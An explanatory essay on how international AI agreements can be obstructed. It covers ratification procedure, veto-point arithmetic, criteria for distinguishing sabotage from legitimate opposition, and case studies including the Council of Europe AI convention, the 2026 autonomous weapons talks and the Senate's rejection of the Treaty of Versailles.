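# Sabotage of International AI Agreements: Disinformation, Coercion and the Weak Points of Ratification

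## How an international agreement becomes binding and what counts as sabotage

An international agreement is a written bargain between states that becomes binding in stages, which can take years. Governments negotiate, adopt and sign a text, and most then need approval from a parliament or the voters at home. The agreement binds nobody until enough states have accepted it. Most opponents use that interval legitimately, by arguing, lobbying and voting no. A few lie about the agreement, threaten the people who have to decide, or use procedure to prevent a decision. "Sabotage of an agreement" is a working term for these methods. The difficulty is distinguishing them from ordinary opposition, so that the term doesn't cover everyone who dislikes a treaty.

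No binding agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) between the leading AI powers has yet gone through ratification, the step by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. The closest is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and two years later only the European Union had ratified it. Most of the evidence on sabotage therefore comes from older treaties on other subjects.

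### From a draft to a binding text

During negotiation, any government whose participation is essential can end the talks by walking out. If decisions require consensus, any single government can block an agreement by objecting.

DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish a treaty's form and content, whether they vote on the text, initial it or sign it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties between states, requires a two-thirds vote by default at an international conference, so just over a third of the states voting can block a text there.

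Each government decides whether to sign a treaty. Signing expresses formal support for the text but usually does not commit the state to joining. A government that refuses to sign keeps only its own country out, unless the treaty cannot enter into force without that country.

Ratification increases the number of people who can block an agreement. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) lists the national bodies that may have to approve a human rights treaty: parliament, senate, crown, head of state or government, or some combination of them. Some countries also hold a referendum. A veto point is any body or vote that can stop the agreement on its own. After approval at home, the state sends a signed document to the treaty's depositary, the custodian of the text, which for many treaties is the UN Secretary-General.

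Ratification can be slow even when no one is trying to obstruct it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the AI convention, points out that signing is often easier than finishing the process at home, which may take a parliamentary decision, talks between ministries, a legal review and new domestic rules. A government also gets some of the credit as soon as it signs. Because inertia explains many stalled treaties, a stall is poor evidence of sabotage.

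Entry into force is the moment when the treaty starts to bind its parties. The treaty's own text sets the condition, typically a number of ratifications and sometimes a list of states that must be among them. The Council of Europe convention combines a number with a requirement about who supplies it: five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council. (Some organisations turn the burden round for amendments by tacit acceptance, under which an adopted change binds states unless enough of them object by a deadline.)

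### The duty that comes with a signature

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified the treaty has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait is unduly long.

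Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it from defeating the treaty's purpose. A state that signed a ban on nuclear tests and then exploded a bomb would plainly breach this duty. But the article does not oblige anyone to ratify, so a state may leave a treaty unratified for twenty years, or its parliament may vote the treaty down, without any breach. The article applies only to states, so it does not cover companies, parties or campaign groups, and it does not cover a foreign government that never signed. It is less clear whether a signatory would breach the article by secretly working against ratification in another country. One could argue that it had acted in bad faith, but the article protects the treaty's purpose, and it is not obvious that this includes its chances in another country's parliament.

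Other articles of the same convention deal with deception and coercion, but only when they are used to bring a state into a treaty. A state tricked into a treaty by another negotiating state may invoke the fraud to escape it (Article 49). Consent obtained by threatening a state's representative has no legal effect (Article 51), and a treaty imposed by unlawful force is void (Article 52). The law of treaties has no comparable remedy when lies or threats lead a state to reject a treaty or keep the treaty from coming into being.

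### Two tables at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, gives the usual account of why governments sign agreements they cannot deliver. Putnam described a negotiation as a game at two tables, where a sensible move at one may be ruinous at the other. At the international table (Level I), a leader bargains with foreign counterparts. At the domestic table (Level II), the leader needs legislators, ministries, interest groups and sometimes the public to accept the resulting deal.

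Putnam's main tool is the win-set, the set of all possible agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. An agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose two countries are negotiating the number of inspections a year. The first country's parliament will accept anything up to 60, and the second's will accept nothing below 40. Any number from 40 to 60 can pass. If the second country now requires a larger majority, so that its minimum rises to 55, the range shrinks to 55 to 60, which favors the second country. If its minimum rises to 65, the win-sets no longer overlap and no agreement is possible.

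Negotiators can use hard-liners at home to press the other side for concessions. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. But if the hard-liners are too strong, they cause what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its promise because it could not get the agreement ratified. Other governments find this hard to distinguish from deliberate cheating, and a government that has changed its mind may prefer to blame its parliament.

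Two further parts of the theory bear on sabotage. First, the vote at home is between the agreement and no agreement, not between the agreement and a better one. Any change to the text counts as a rejection unless all the other parties accept it, so a legislator can defeat a treaty even with an amendment that improves it. (States do sometimes attach reservations, which exclude or alter part of a treaty for themselves.) Second, a majority can be much thinner than it looks. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 per cent of constituents like version A and would rather have nothing than version B, another 45 per cent feel the reverse, and the last 10 per cent prefer B but would take either. Each version beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so a false claim that moved 6 per cent of constituents from supporting A to opposing it would defeat it. Under a two-thirds rule, neither version would pass even without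 the false claim.

Opponents can also defeat an agreement before the vote, because negotiators drop proposals they expect to be voted down. Putnam notes that talks between the United States and Iran on trading arms for hostages collapsed as soon as the public learned of them, though both governments seem to have wanted the deal. Attacks on agreements are hard to count because they can succeed before there is a treaty.

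### The arithmetic of vetoes

How much a veto point matters depends on how many there are and whether the treaty can proceed without some of them. The US Senate is the best-known single veto point. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block one when all 100 are present. Jimmy Carter complained in his memoirs, which Putnam quotes, that because of this rule "many treaties are never considered for ratification".

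Every state has two senators whatever its size, so the 34 senators who can block a treaty could come from 17 states. By the U.S. Census Bureau's estimates for July 2025, the 17 smallest states, from Wyoming up to Kansas, have 25,158,105 of the country's 341,784,857 inhabitants, or 7.4 per cent. That is a lower limit and unlikely in practice, since the senators of Vermont and Hawaii seldom agree on much with those of Wyoming and Idaho. The senators of the 17 largest states, which hold about 70 per cent of the population, could also block a treaty. A defeat in the Senate is therefore weak evidence of what most Americans think of a treaty.

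An agreement that needs many approvals can be likely to fail even when each approval is likely. Some European Union agreements need approval in all 27 member states. If each of 27 parliaments is 95 per cent likely to approve, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them approve is 0.95 to the power of 27, or about 25 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance, each parliament would have to be about 97.5 per cent likely to approve. But parliaments watch one another, and if they tend to approve or refuse together, the chance that all approve is higher than 25 per cent. It would reach 95 per cent if they always made the same decision.

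The rule for entry into force can matter more than any single government's attitude to the treaty. Suppose each state independently has an even chance of ratifying. If five named states must all ratify, the treaty has a one in 32 chance of entering into force, or about 3 per cent. If any five of ten states are enough, the chance is 62 per cent (638 of the 1,024 possible combinations of decisions include at least five ratifications). Now suppose an opponent makes one of the required states certain to refuse, perhaps by threatening it. Under the first rule, the treaty cannot enter into force. Under the second, it can still get five ratifications from the other nine states, and its chance falls by 12 percentage points to 50 per cent.

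The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a real example of an agreement that requires ratification by a long list of named states. Negotiators drafted it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, describes these states as the members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. If each state had independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the treaty would have had only about a one in ten chance of entering into force.

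The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states whose ratification is still needed: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga joined in July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, which raised the number of parties to 179. This did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force, because Tonga is not one of the states whose ratification is required.

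The Russian step also shows how one country's refusal to ratify can lead another to withdraw its ratification. The US Senate refused its consent on 13 October 1999. Russia ratified the next year, and when it withdrew its ratification 23 years later, it said it was mirroring the American position. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, adds that Russia remains a signatory and so must not act against the treaty's object or purpose.

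The drafters included the list because a test ban without the states able to test would have bound only those that could not. An AI agreement without the countries that build the strongest systems would have the same defect. The test ban treaty has still been of some use before entering into force. The Korea Times reports fewer than 12 test explosions in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, although no one knows how much of that restraint is due to the treaty.

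### Three tests

None of the refusals above is sabotage on its face. A senator who votes no is using a veto point as intended. Calling a campaign sabotage requires showing that it failed at least one of three tests, which concern deception, coercion and procedure.

Opponents of an agreement fail the deception test if they knowingly mislead the people who decide on it. They might claim that the text contains a clause it does not contain, invent evidence that the foreign partner is cheating, or hide who is speaking, as when a foreign government or a company writes to legislators in the guise of local citizens. Such a letter fails the test even if every sentence in it is true, because legislators weigh a letter partly by who sent it. A prediction such as "We will lose jobs under this treaty" may turn out to be wrong without being a lie. Someone who repeats a false claim in good faith spreads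 misinformation, which may do just as much damage, but it is disinformation only if the speaker knows the claim is false.

An act meets the coercion test if it threatens harm to a person or a state in order to change a vote. Threatening a legislator with violence clearly qualifies. Threatening to vote the legislator out or fund a rival's campaign does not, since representatives are supposed to fear their voters. The line is less clear between states. Putnam treats retaliation in trade disputes as a normal bargaining tool and advises governments to aim it at the undecided. A reasonable line separates declining to do a favour from threatening an injury, but some cases will be hard to classify.

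An actor fails the procedure test by using the rules to prevent any decision rather than to seek a different one. This test is contested because delaying a vote is usually legal, and the rules that allow it exist for good reasons, such as protecting minorities and giving legislators time to read. The same postponement can serve a committee that wants to study two hundred pages and a chairman who hopes the session will end first. Where a referendum has a turnout quorum, opponents can also win by staying at home. Preventing a vote leaves nobody responsible for the outcome, because there is no record of who decided and why. That seems right as a reply to people who say that whatever the rules permit is fair, and that those who dislike the result should change the rules. But it is an argument about accountability, not dishonesty, so a case that fails only the procedure test is weaker than one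 that involves lies or threats.

Open opposition and hard lobbying pass all three tests. An industry may spend heavily on advertisements under its own name, and a foreign ambassador may urge senators to reject a treaty. Putnam counts Japanese officials visiting Capitol Hill and British diplomats courting Irish-American leaders as everyday diplomacy. They were trying to get agreements approved, but lobbying against an agreement is the same activity. Supporters also lobby hard. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects to get the Panama treaty ratified.

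Under this narrow definition, a small lie counts as sabotage but a large, honest advertising campaign does not, even though the campaign may sway more votes. A broader definition would be worse, though. Some treaties deserve to fail, and if strong opposition alone counted as sabotage, any government that lost a vote could use the word to discredit its critics.

### Evidence of intent

Deception and the misuse of procedure both depend on what someone knew or wanted, which outsiders can rarely observe. The best evidence comes from admissions, archives and court findings. Participants sometimes admit what they did, in memoirs, interviews or leaked messages, though people who worked on a winning campaign have a motive to exaggerate their part in it. Archives are better because officials wrote the papers before they knew the outcome, but governments open them decades later and choose what to keep.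 Court findings rest on evidence that the other side had a chance to challenge, but they are rare, since lying about a treaty is often not a crime. A court that does rule may settle a narrower point, such as who paid for an advertisement.

Weaker evidence is much more common. A false claim does not prove that the speaker knew it was false, and gaining from a treaty's failure does not prove that a company or state did anything to cause it. Proof of intent is also not proof of effect, since a forger may have meant to defeat an agreement that was already ten votes short of ratification.

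The better kinds of evidence become public late. Old cases look more like sabotage than recent ones partly because the archives have opened, and the best-hidden campaigns are missing from every list. Hardly any of this evidence is public yet for recent fights over AI rules, so the right conclusion will often be that sabotage has not been shown, which does not mean that none took place.

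## The Council of Europe AI convention and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe finished its AI convention in 2024, but not enough states have ratified it yet for it to take effect. The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty. In both negotiations, powerful states pressed for weaker terms, mostly openly.

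### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe began looking into an AI treaty in 2019, and in 2022 it assigned a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to negotiate one. Only the Council's member states could vote on the committee, while the United States, Canada and Japan attended as observers. Even so, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, concluded that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks.

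The treaty obliges each party to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but the treaty largely exempts national security uses. Much of the wording is loose. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, attributes the "very general and abstract provisions" to the need to accommodate different legal and political systems. Parties will report to a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of the states that have joined.

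### The dispute over private companies

The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover companies acting on their own behalf. The European Commission wanted them covered by default, according to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, while the American negotiators wanted them covered only if their own government chose to include them. By early 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. They offered to let each country opt in to covering companies, and the EU proposed letting countries opt out instead.

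If a government does nothing, the treaty covers its companies under the opt-out proposal but not under the opt-in proposal. To exempt them under the opt-out, the government has to take a public and possibly embarrassing step.

Hoxtell explains that the American negotiators did not want to get ahead of domestic policy by promising rules for companies, because Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. The EU had less at stake because its own AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty contained. Many member states, including Germany and France, also preferred a looser treaty with many parties to a strict one with few.

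Under the final text, each party must address the risks from private companies and state in a declaration how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", which could be strong or weak. PACE, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, unanimously called this "a significant loophole" in April 2024 and urged member states to apply the principles directly. The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations so far. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles to companies, the EU through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

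None of this amounts to sabotage. A state is free to withhold its own participation, so threatening not to sign does not meet the coercion test. There is no sign that the five governments lied about the text.

The procedure is more open to criticism. Ævarsdóttir attended the committee's plenary meetings, but only potential parties could attend the drafting sessions. She complained that the drafters settled the treaty's scope at the last moment, leaving the plenary no time for meaningful debate. CAIDP, an advocacy group on AI policy, blamed non-member states for shutting out non-governmental organisations. These complaints about secrecy are fair, but the closed sessions produced a decision, so they pass the procedure test.

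The clearest case of deliberate delay came from the European Union, which later became the first to ratify the treaty. Hoxtell found that the European Commission slowed the talks on purpose in 2022 because EU governments had not yet given it a negotiating mandate and the AI Act was unfinished. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023.

### Two years and one ratification

The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The EU and nine states signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all members of the G7 group of rich democracies as signatories, but no EU country has signed in its own name, so this is true only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy.

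The European Parliament cleared the way for the EU to ratify the convention by giving its consent, with 455 votes to 101 and 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the vote as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had already signed in 2024. The EU ratified the convention at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026).

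By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention. Entry into force requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. If the fifth came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

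This treaty would be hard to sabotage during ratification. Fifteen member states of the Council have signed, and ratification by any three would meet the minimum required from member states. An opponent would have to stop 13 of the 15, and even that would fail if other members signed and ratified. No single parliament is worth attacking, whereas any one of the 44 states that must ratify the nuclear test ban can keep it from entering into force.

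Three explanations for the delay remain: neglect, unfinished domestic law, and reluctance to start the Conference of the Parties. The EU's example supports the second. Portfolio, reporting the work of international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, points out that the EU could go first because it had already passed the AI Act. A government without such a law must either write one or conclude that its existing laws are enough.

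Jimoh's more political suggestion is that governments are wary of the Conference. It could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the treaty and monitor how parties apply it, and over time it might develop shared expectations that limit what a government can do at home. Governments may dislike this more if their competitors have not joined. The suggestion is plausible, but Jimoh offers it only as a possibility and does not name a government that has admitted to it. One reason to doubt it is that the first parties will shape the early interpretations, so a government worried about them might do better to join and argue its case.

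Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies, so the old dispute over companies can't easily explain why it has not ratified. Slow procedure and low priority probably explain more of the delay than organised resistance does, since the treaty has no deadline and a government that puts it off faces almost no consequences. This is a guess, but it fits a list of signatories as varied as Andorra, Japan and Ukraine better than a hidden campaign would.

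The delay also makes the compromise over companies look worse. The EU accepted a looser text to bring in more states, and all five governments that had threatened not to sign did sign, but none of them has ratified.

Some web pages report that the treaty is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) described the opening correctly, but an August 2025 update to the page says that the treaty has enough ratifications to take effect on 1 November 2025, and lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova as having ratified it. None of the four had, and France had not even signed. Nothing suggests that anyone knew the claim was false, so it is misinformation at most, and it makes the treaty look more successful than it is. It could still do harm, since a legislator who thinks the treaty is in force has no reason to press for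 ratification.

### The consensus rule in the weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty among 128 states that restricts specific types of weapons through separate protocols. It has five protocols, including one on mines and booby traps. Many governments want a sixth on autonomous weapons, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any member state can block it.

The CCW decides procedure as well as substance by consensus, so unlike many international bodies it cannot settle a dispute over the agenda by majority vote. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there has gone from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible". Løvold's article is the most detailed account of the November talks, and it appeared in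 a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. News agency reports support its main points, though not every detail from the closed sessions.

The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Nine abstained, including China. The resolution passed easily, but under the CCW's consensus rule one determined opponent can block a proposal even with that much support.

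### Geneva, November 2026

The trouble began on 12 and 13 November at two smaller meetings of CCW states, called to review the existing protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines. Russia refused to accept the agendas unless the other states agreed to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and end the whole slot if any state reported a breach. Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda.

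Russia was targeting the EU, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to Løvold, Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United Kingdom also objected, as did the United States, even though it opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Russia raised the same objection on 16 November, when the CCW's five-day review conference opened. Its main business was a proposal to start negotiating on autonomous weapons. The conference stopped before noon without an agenda, and its Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, spent the rest of the day privately seeking a compromise. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week.

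Russia used a dispute about speaking slots to hold up every other decision, and the majority had no remedy. This is the closest either negotiation comes to failing the procedure test. The delay was sabotage if Russia's aim was to use up the time left for the weapons proposal.

Russia clearly obstructed the meetings, but it is not clear that it did so to prevent a decision on autonomous weapons. It had made the same demand at the two meetings the week before, where no one was proposing a treaty on such weapons, which suggests that its quarrel with the EU was real. Campaigners offered a different motive, that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The conference did eventually reach a decision.

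The dispute over wording was more conventional. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, or it may have been the common bargaining tactic of citing an inflexible authority at home.

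The majority kept making concessions through Friday night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The states adopted that weaker version on Saturday 21 November. They will spend two years negotiating an instrument, with 2028 as the target, and have not settled whether it will be binding. Because they must agree by consensus, an opponent that dislikes the result can block it in 2028. Thoeni called the mandate a "concrete result", and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement while conceding that the glass might be half empty. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles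 Times, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complaining that states had merely agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

On the wording, the evidence shows only opposition. Russia stated what it would not accept, and the other states agreed to something else, as a consensus rule requires. Løvold also describes the United States as chipping away at the text, in November and at an expert meeting in September. Washington had openly proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within one year. Governments had months to prepare for a clash, since *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported the two countries' resistance in early September.

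Israel voted against the October resolution and opposed binding rules in Geneva. Mother Jones (2026) groups Israel with the United States and Russia as arms-producing nations but does not report Israel's reasons. The vote and the stated position were open opposition, and there is no evidence that Israel did anything more.

The majority could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. They adopted their ban in 1997, and the head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged governments to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons. Russia could not block such a treaty, but it would not have to join it either.

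### The American and Chinese positions in 2026

US policy has moved away from multilateral AI agreements since 2024. The Biden administration officials who negotiated the Council of Europe treaty hoped it would unite democracies around the responsible use of AI by governments, and saw it as useful in the contest with China. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the US delegation rejected global governance of AI.

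The same month, the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Asia Financial reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, and that China also did not. The non-binding declaration set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. The United States had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits, along with about 60 other countries.

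Washington's reasons for refusing are not fully clear. Yasmin Afina, an adviser to the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the new text. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Any of these could have influenced Washington, which had also changed administrations since the earlier summits.

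Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a broader reason for American caution in November, arguing that US laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Anyone who believes this will distrust an agreement that slows American companies, especially if China might cheat.

China's position is less clear. It abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, which fits what the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls its "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Its leaders endorse human control of AI in general terms, but China, like the United States, has avoided signing detailed commitments on military use.

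All of this passes the three tests. Declining to sign a declaration doesn't deceive anyone or prevent others from signing. The US government threatened other states over shipping rules at the International Maritime Organization, but there seem to be no comparable reports about these AI agreements.

### The understanding at Shenzhen

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the weapons conference was still deadlocked in Geneva. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but he mentioned no written text.

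The lack of a published text matters because Bessent described the commitment in more than one way. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and later to a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would require a human to take part in an armed drone's decision to destroy a single truck, but the second might not, since a strike on one truck is hardly a major operation.

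The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not establish that both presidents made the same promise.

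An unwritten understanding has advantages over a treaty. Two leaders can reach one in an hour, without asking the Senate or waiting for other states to ratify. A third country cannot block it over a dispute about speaking slots. Opponents have no clause to misquote or vote to influence. Two rivals with suspicious publics may be able to agree this way when a treaty would be hopeless.

American presidents, though, often sign joint statements and other agreements without submitting them to the Senate as treaties, so a wish to avoid the Senate does not explain the lack of a published text at Shenzhen. Perhaps the two sides ran out of time, could not agree on the wording, or preferred not to commit themselves.

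An unwritten understanding has serious drawbacks. Military commanders have no agreed rule to follow, and neither government can cite a provision that the other has broken. An oral promise can bind a state in principle, but the Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, so the duty that comes with a signature does not apply. The understanding may also last no longer than the two presidents' interest in it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

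An unwritten agreement is also easier to misrepresent, because the public has no text to check claims against. It can compare Bessent's account only with the Chinese one. The differences between the two do not prove deception, since governments routinely emphasise different parts of the same conversation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A single jointly published sentence there would settle whether the commitment covers every military decision or only major operations.

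## The US Senate votes on the League of Nations and the disability convention

If the United States and China turned their understanding on AI into a treaty, it would need the consent of the US Senate, where 34 senators can block it. Two earlier treaties failed there despite winning clear majorities. The Treaty of Versailles, which made peace with Germany after the First World War and created the League of Nations, fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds in March 1920. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities fell five short in December 2012.

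### Lodge's delay and his reservations

President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in person. Republicans had just won control of the Senate, and Wilson took no senators with him to Paris. This offended the Senate, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*.

The main dispute was over Article 10 of the League's Covenant, its founding charter. In the text reproduced by the historian KC Johnson, members promise to "respect and preserve" one another's territory and independence against outside attack, and the League's Council "shall advise upon the means" of doing so. Opponents argued that this handed America's war powers to the Council, according to the history blog Roads to the Great War (2023). Neither side had to lie about the text, because it could plausibly be read either way. The promise itself supports the opponents' reading,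 while the word "advise" supports Wilson's, since a body that advises cannot order anyone to war.

The opponents formed two groups. The Irreconcilables, a dozen or so senators led by William Borah of Idaho, rejected the League on any terms. The Reservationists would accept it with conditions. Their leader, Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, was both the Republican majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, so he controlled when the treaty reached the floor.

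Lodge first delayed the treaty, spending about two weeks reading it aloud in committee and then holding about six weeks of hearings. The treaty had wide support, including resolutions from 32 state legislatures, and the delay gave its critics time to organise. In his memoirs, Lodge recalled telling Borah that spring that an immediate straight vote could not defeat the treaty and that they should proceed by amendment and reservation. This is unusually good evidence that he planned to delay the treaty, though not that he planned to kill it, since he always maintained that he would accept it with his conditions and twice voted for it in that form.

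Lodge's amendments, which would have reopened the negotiations, failed in September 1919, so he turned to reservations, which would change only America's own commitments. The Senate can attach a reservation by a simple majority, but it needs two-thirds to approve a treaty. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75* records that on 8 November the Senate voted 50 to 35 for a reservation making the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations if it left the League. That majority would have been too small to approve the treaty.

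The Senate adopted fourteen reservations but did not accept every one proposed. According to Voteview, it rejected, 36 to 56, a reservation that would have kept any question of American "honor and interest" from going to arbitration or the League's Council.

Lodge also required at least three of the four principal allied powers to accept the reservations in writing before American ratification could take effect, according to the resolution reprinted in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919). Two refusals would therefore have kept the United States out. The requirement looks designed to block ratification, but it might not have done so, because in January 1920 Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary, publicly urged Britain to accept American membership with reservations.

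### Wilson's refusal and the three defeats

Most Democratic senators wanted the treaty and urged Wilson to accept Lodge's reservations, according to Macmillan's textbook account, *The Fight for the Treaty*. They thought the essentials would survive. Wilson said the reservations cut "the very heart out of the treaty" and set out on a national speaking tour to defend it. He collapsed in Colorado on 25 September and soon afterwards suffered a stroke that partly paralysed him. From his bedroom he told Democrats to oppose every reservation.

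On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with reservations by 39 votes to 55. The Democrats then spent several hours trying to win over the milder Reservationists, according to a newspaper report of the day, *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, but a second vote failed by 41 to 51. The treaty without reservations also failed, by 38 to 53.

The 55 votes against the first version came from 42 Democrats and 13 Irreconcilables, so the treaty's strongest supporters voted with its strongest opponents. As in Putnam's example of two rival versions, most senators wanted some version of the agreement but were divided over which one. With 94 senators voting, the treaty needed 63 votes and fell 24 short. The Democrats could have supplied all 24, and the 13 Irreconcilables could not have blocked the treaty alone.

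In March 1920, 21 Democrats defied Wilson and voted for the treaty with reservations. It won a majority, 49 to 35, but needed 56 votes. It would have passed if seven of the 23 Democrats who still voted no had changed sides. (The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center mistakenly gives the result as 35 to 49.) Even with 56 votes, the country might not have joined the League, because the president has to complete a ratification and Wilson had clearly signaled that he would not. The United States made a separate peace with Germany in August 1921, according to Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?*, and never joined the League.

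Historians disagree about who was responsible. Denna Fleming, writing in the early 1930s, blamed Lodge and his allies. Thomas Bailey's *Woodrow Wilson and the Great Betrayal* (1945) mostly blamed Wilson, who told his own party to vote the treaty down. John Milton Cooper later gave more weight to the stroke, which he thought had left Wilson unable to compromise. Bailey has the better case on the narrow question of which votes defeated the treaty. But Lodge wrote terms he knew Wilson would hate, and had used up the months when Wilson was healthy enough to bargain.

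Two Pittsburgh magnates, Henry Clay Frick and Andrew Mellon, helped pay for the Irreconcilables' campaign, and the League for the Preservation of American Independence spread the case against the Covenant. One of its pamphlets, *Would President Wilson's Covenant of the League of Nations Prevent War?* (Hobbs, 1920), attacked Wilson's record as a forecaster during the war. This was rough but ordinary politics, and both the group and the author put their names on the pamphlet. A short book in favour of the League of Nations, published by Funk & Wagnalls (1924), blamed the "unscrupulous propaganda" of the Irreconcilables, but a disappointed supporter's complaint is weak evidence that they lied.

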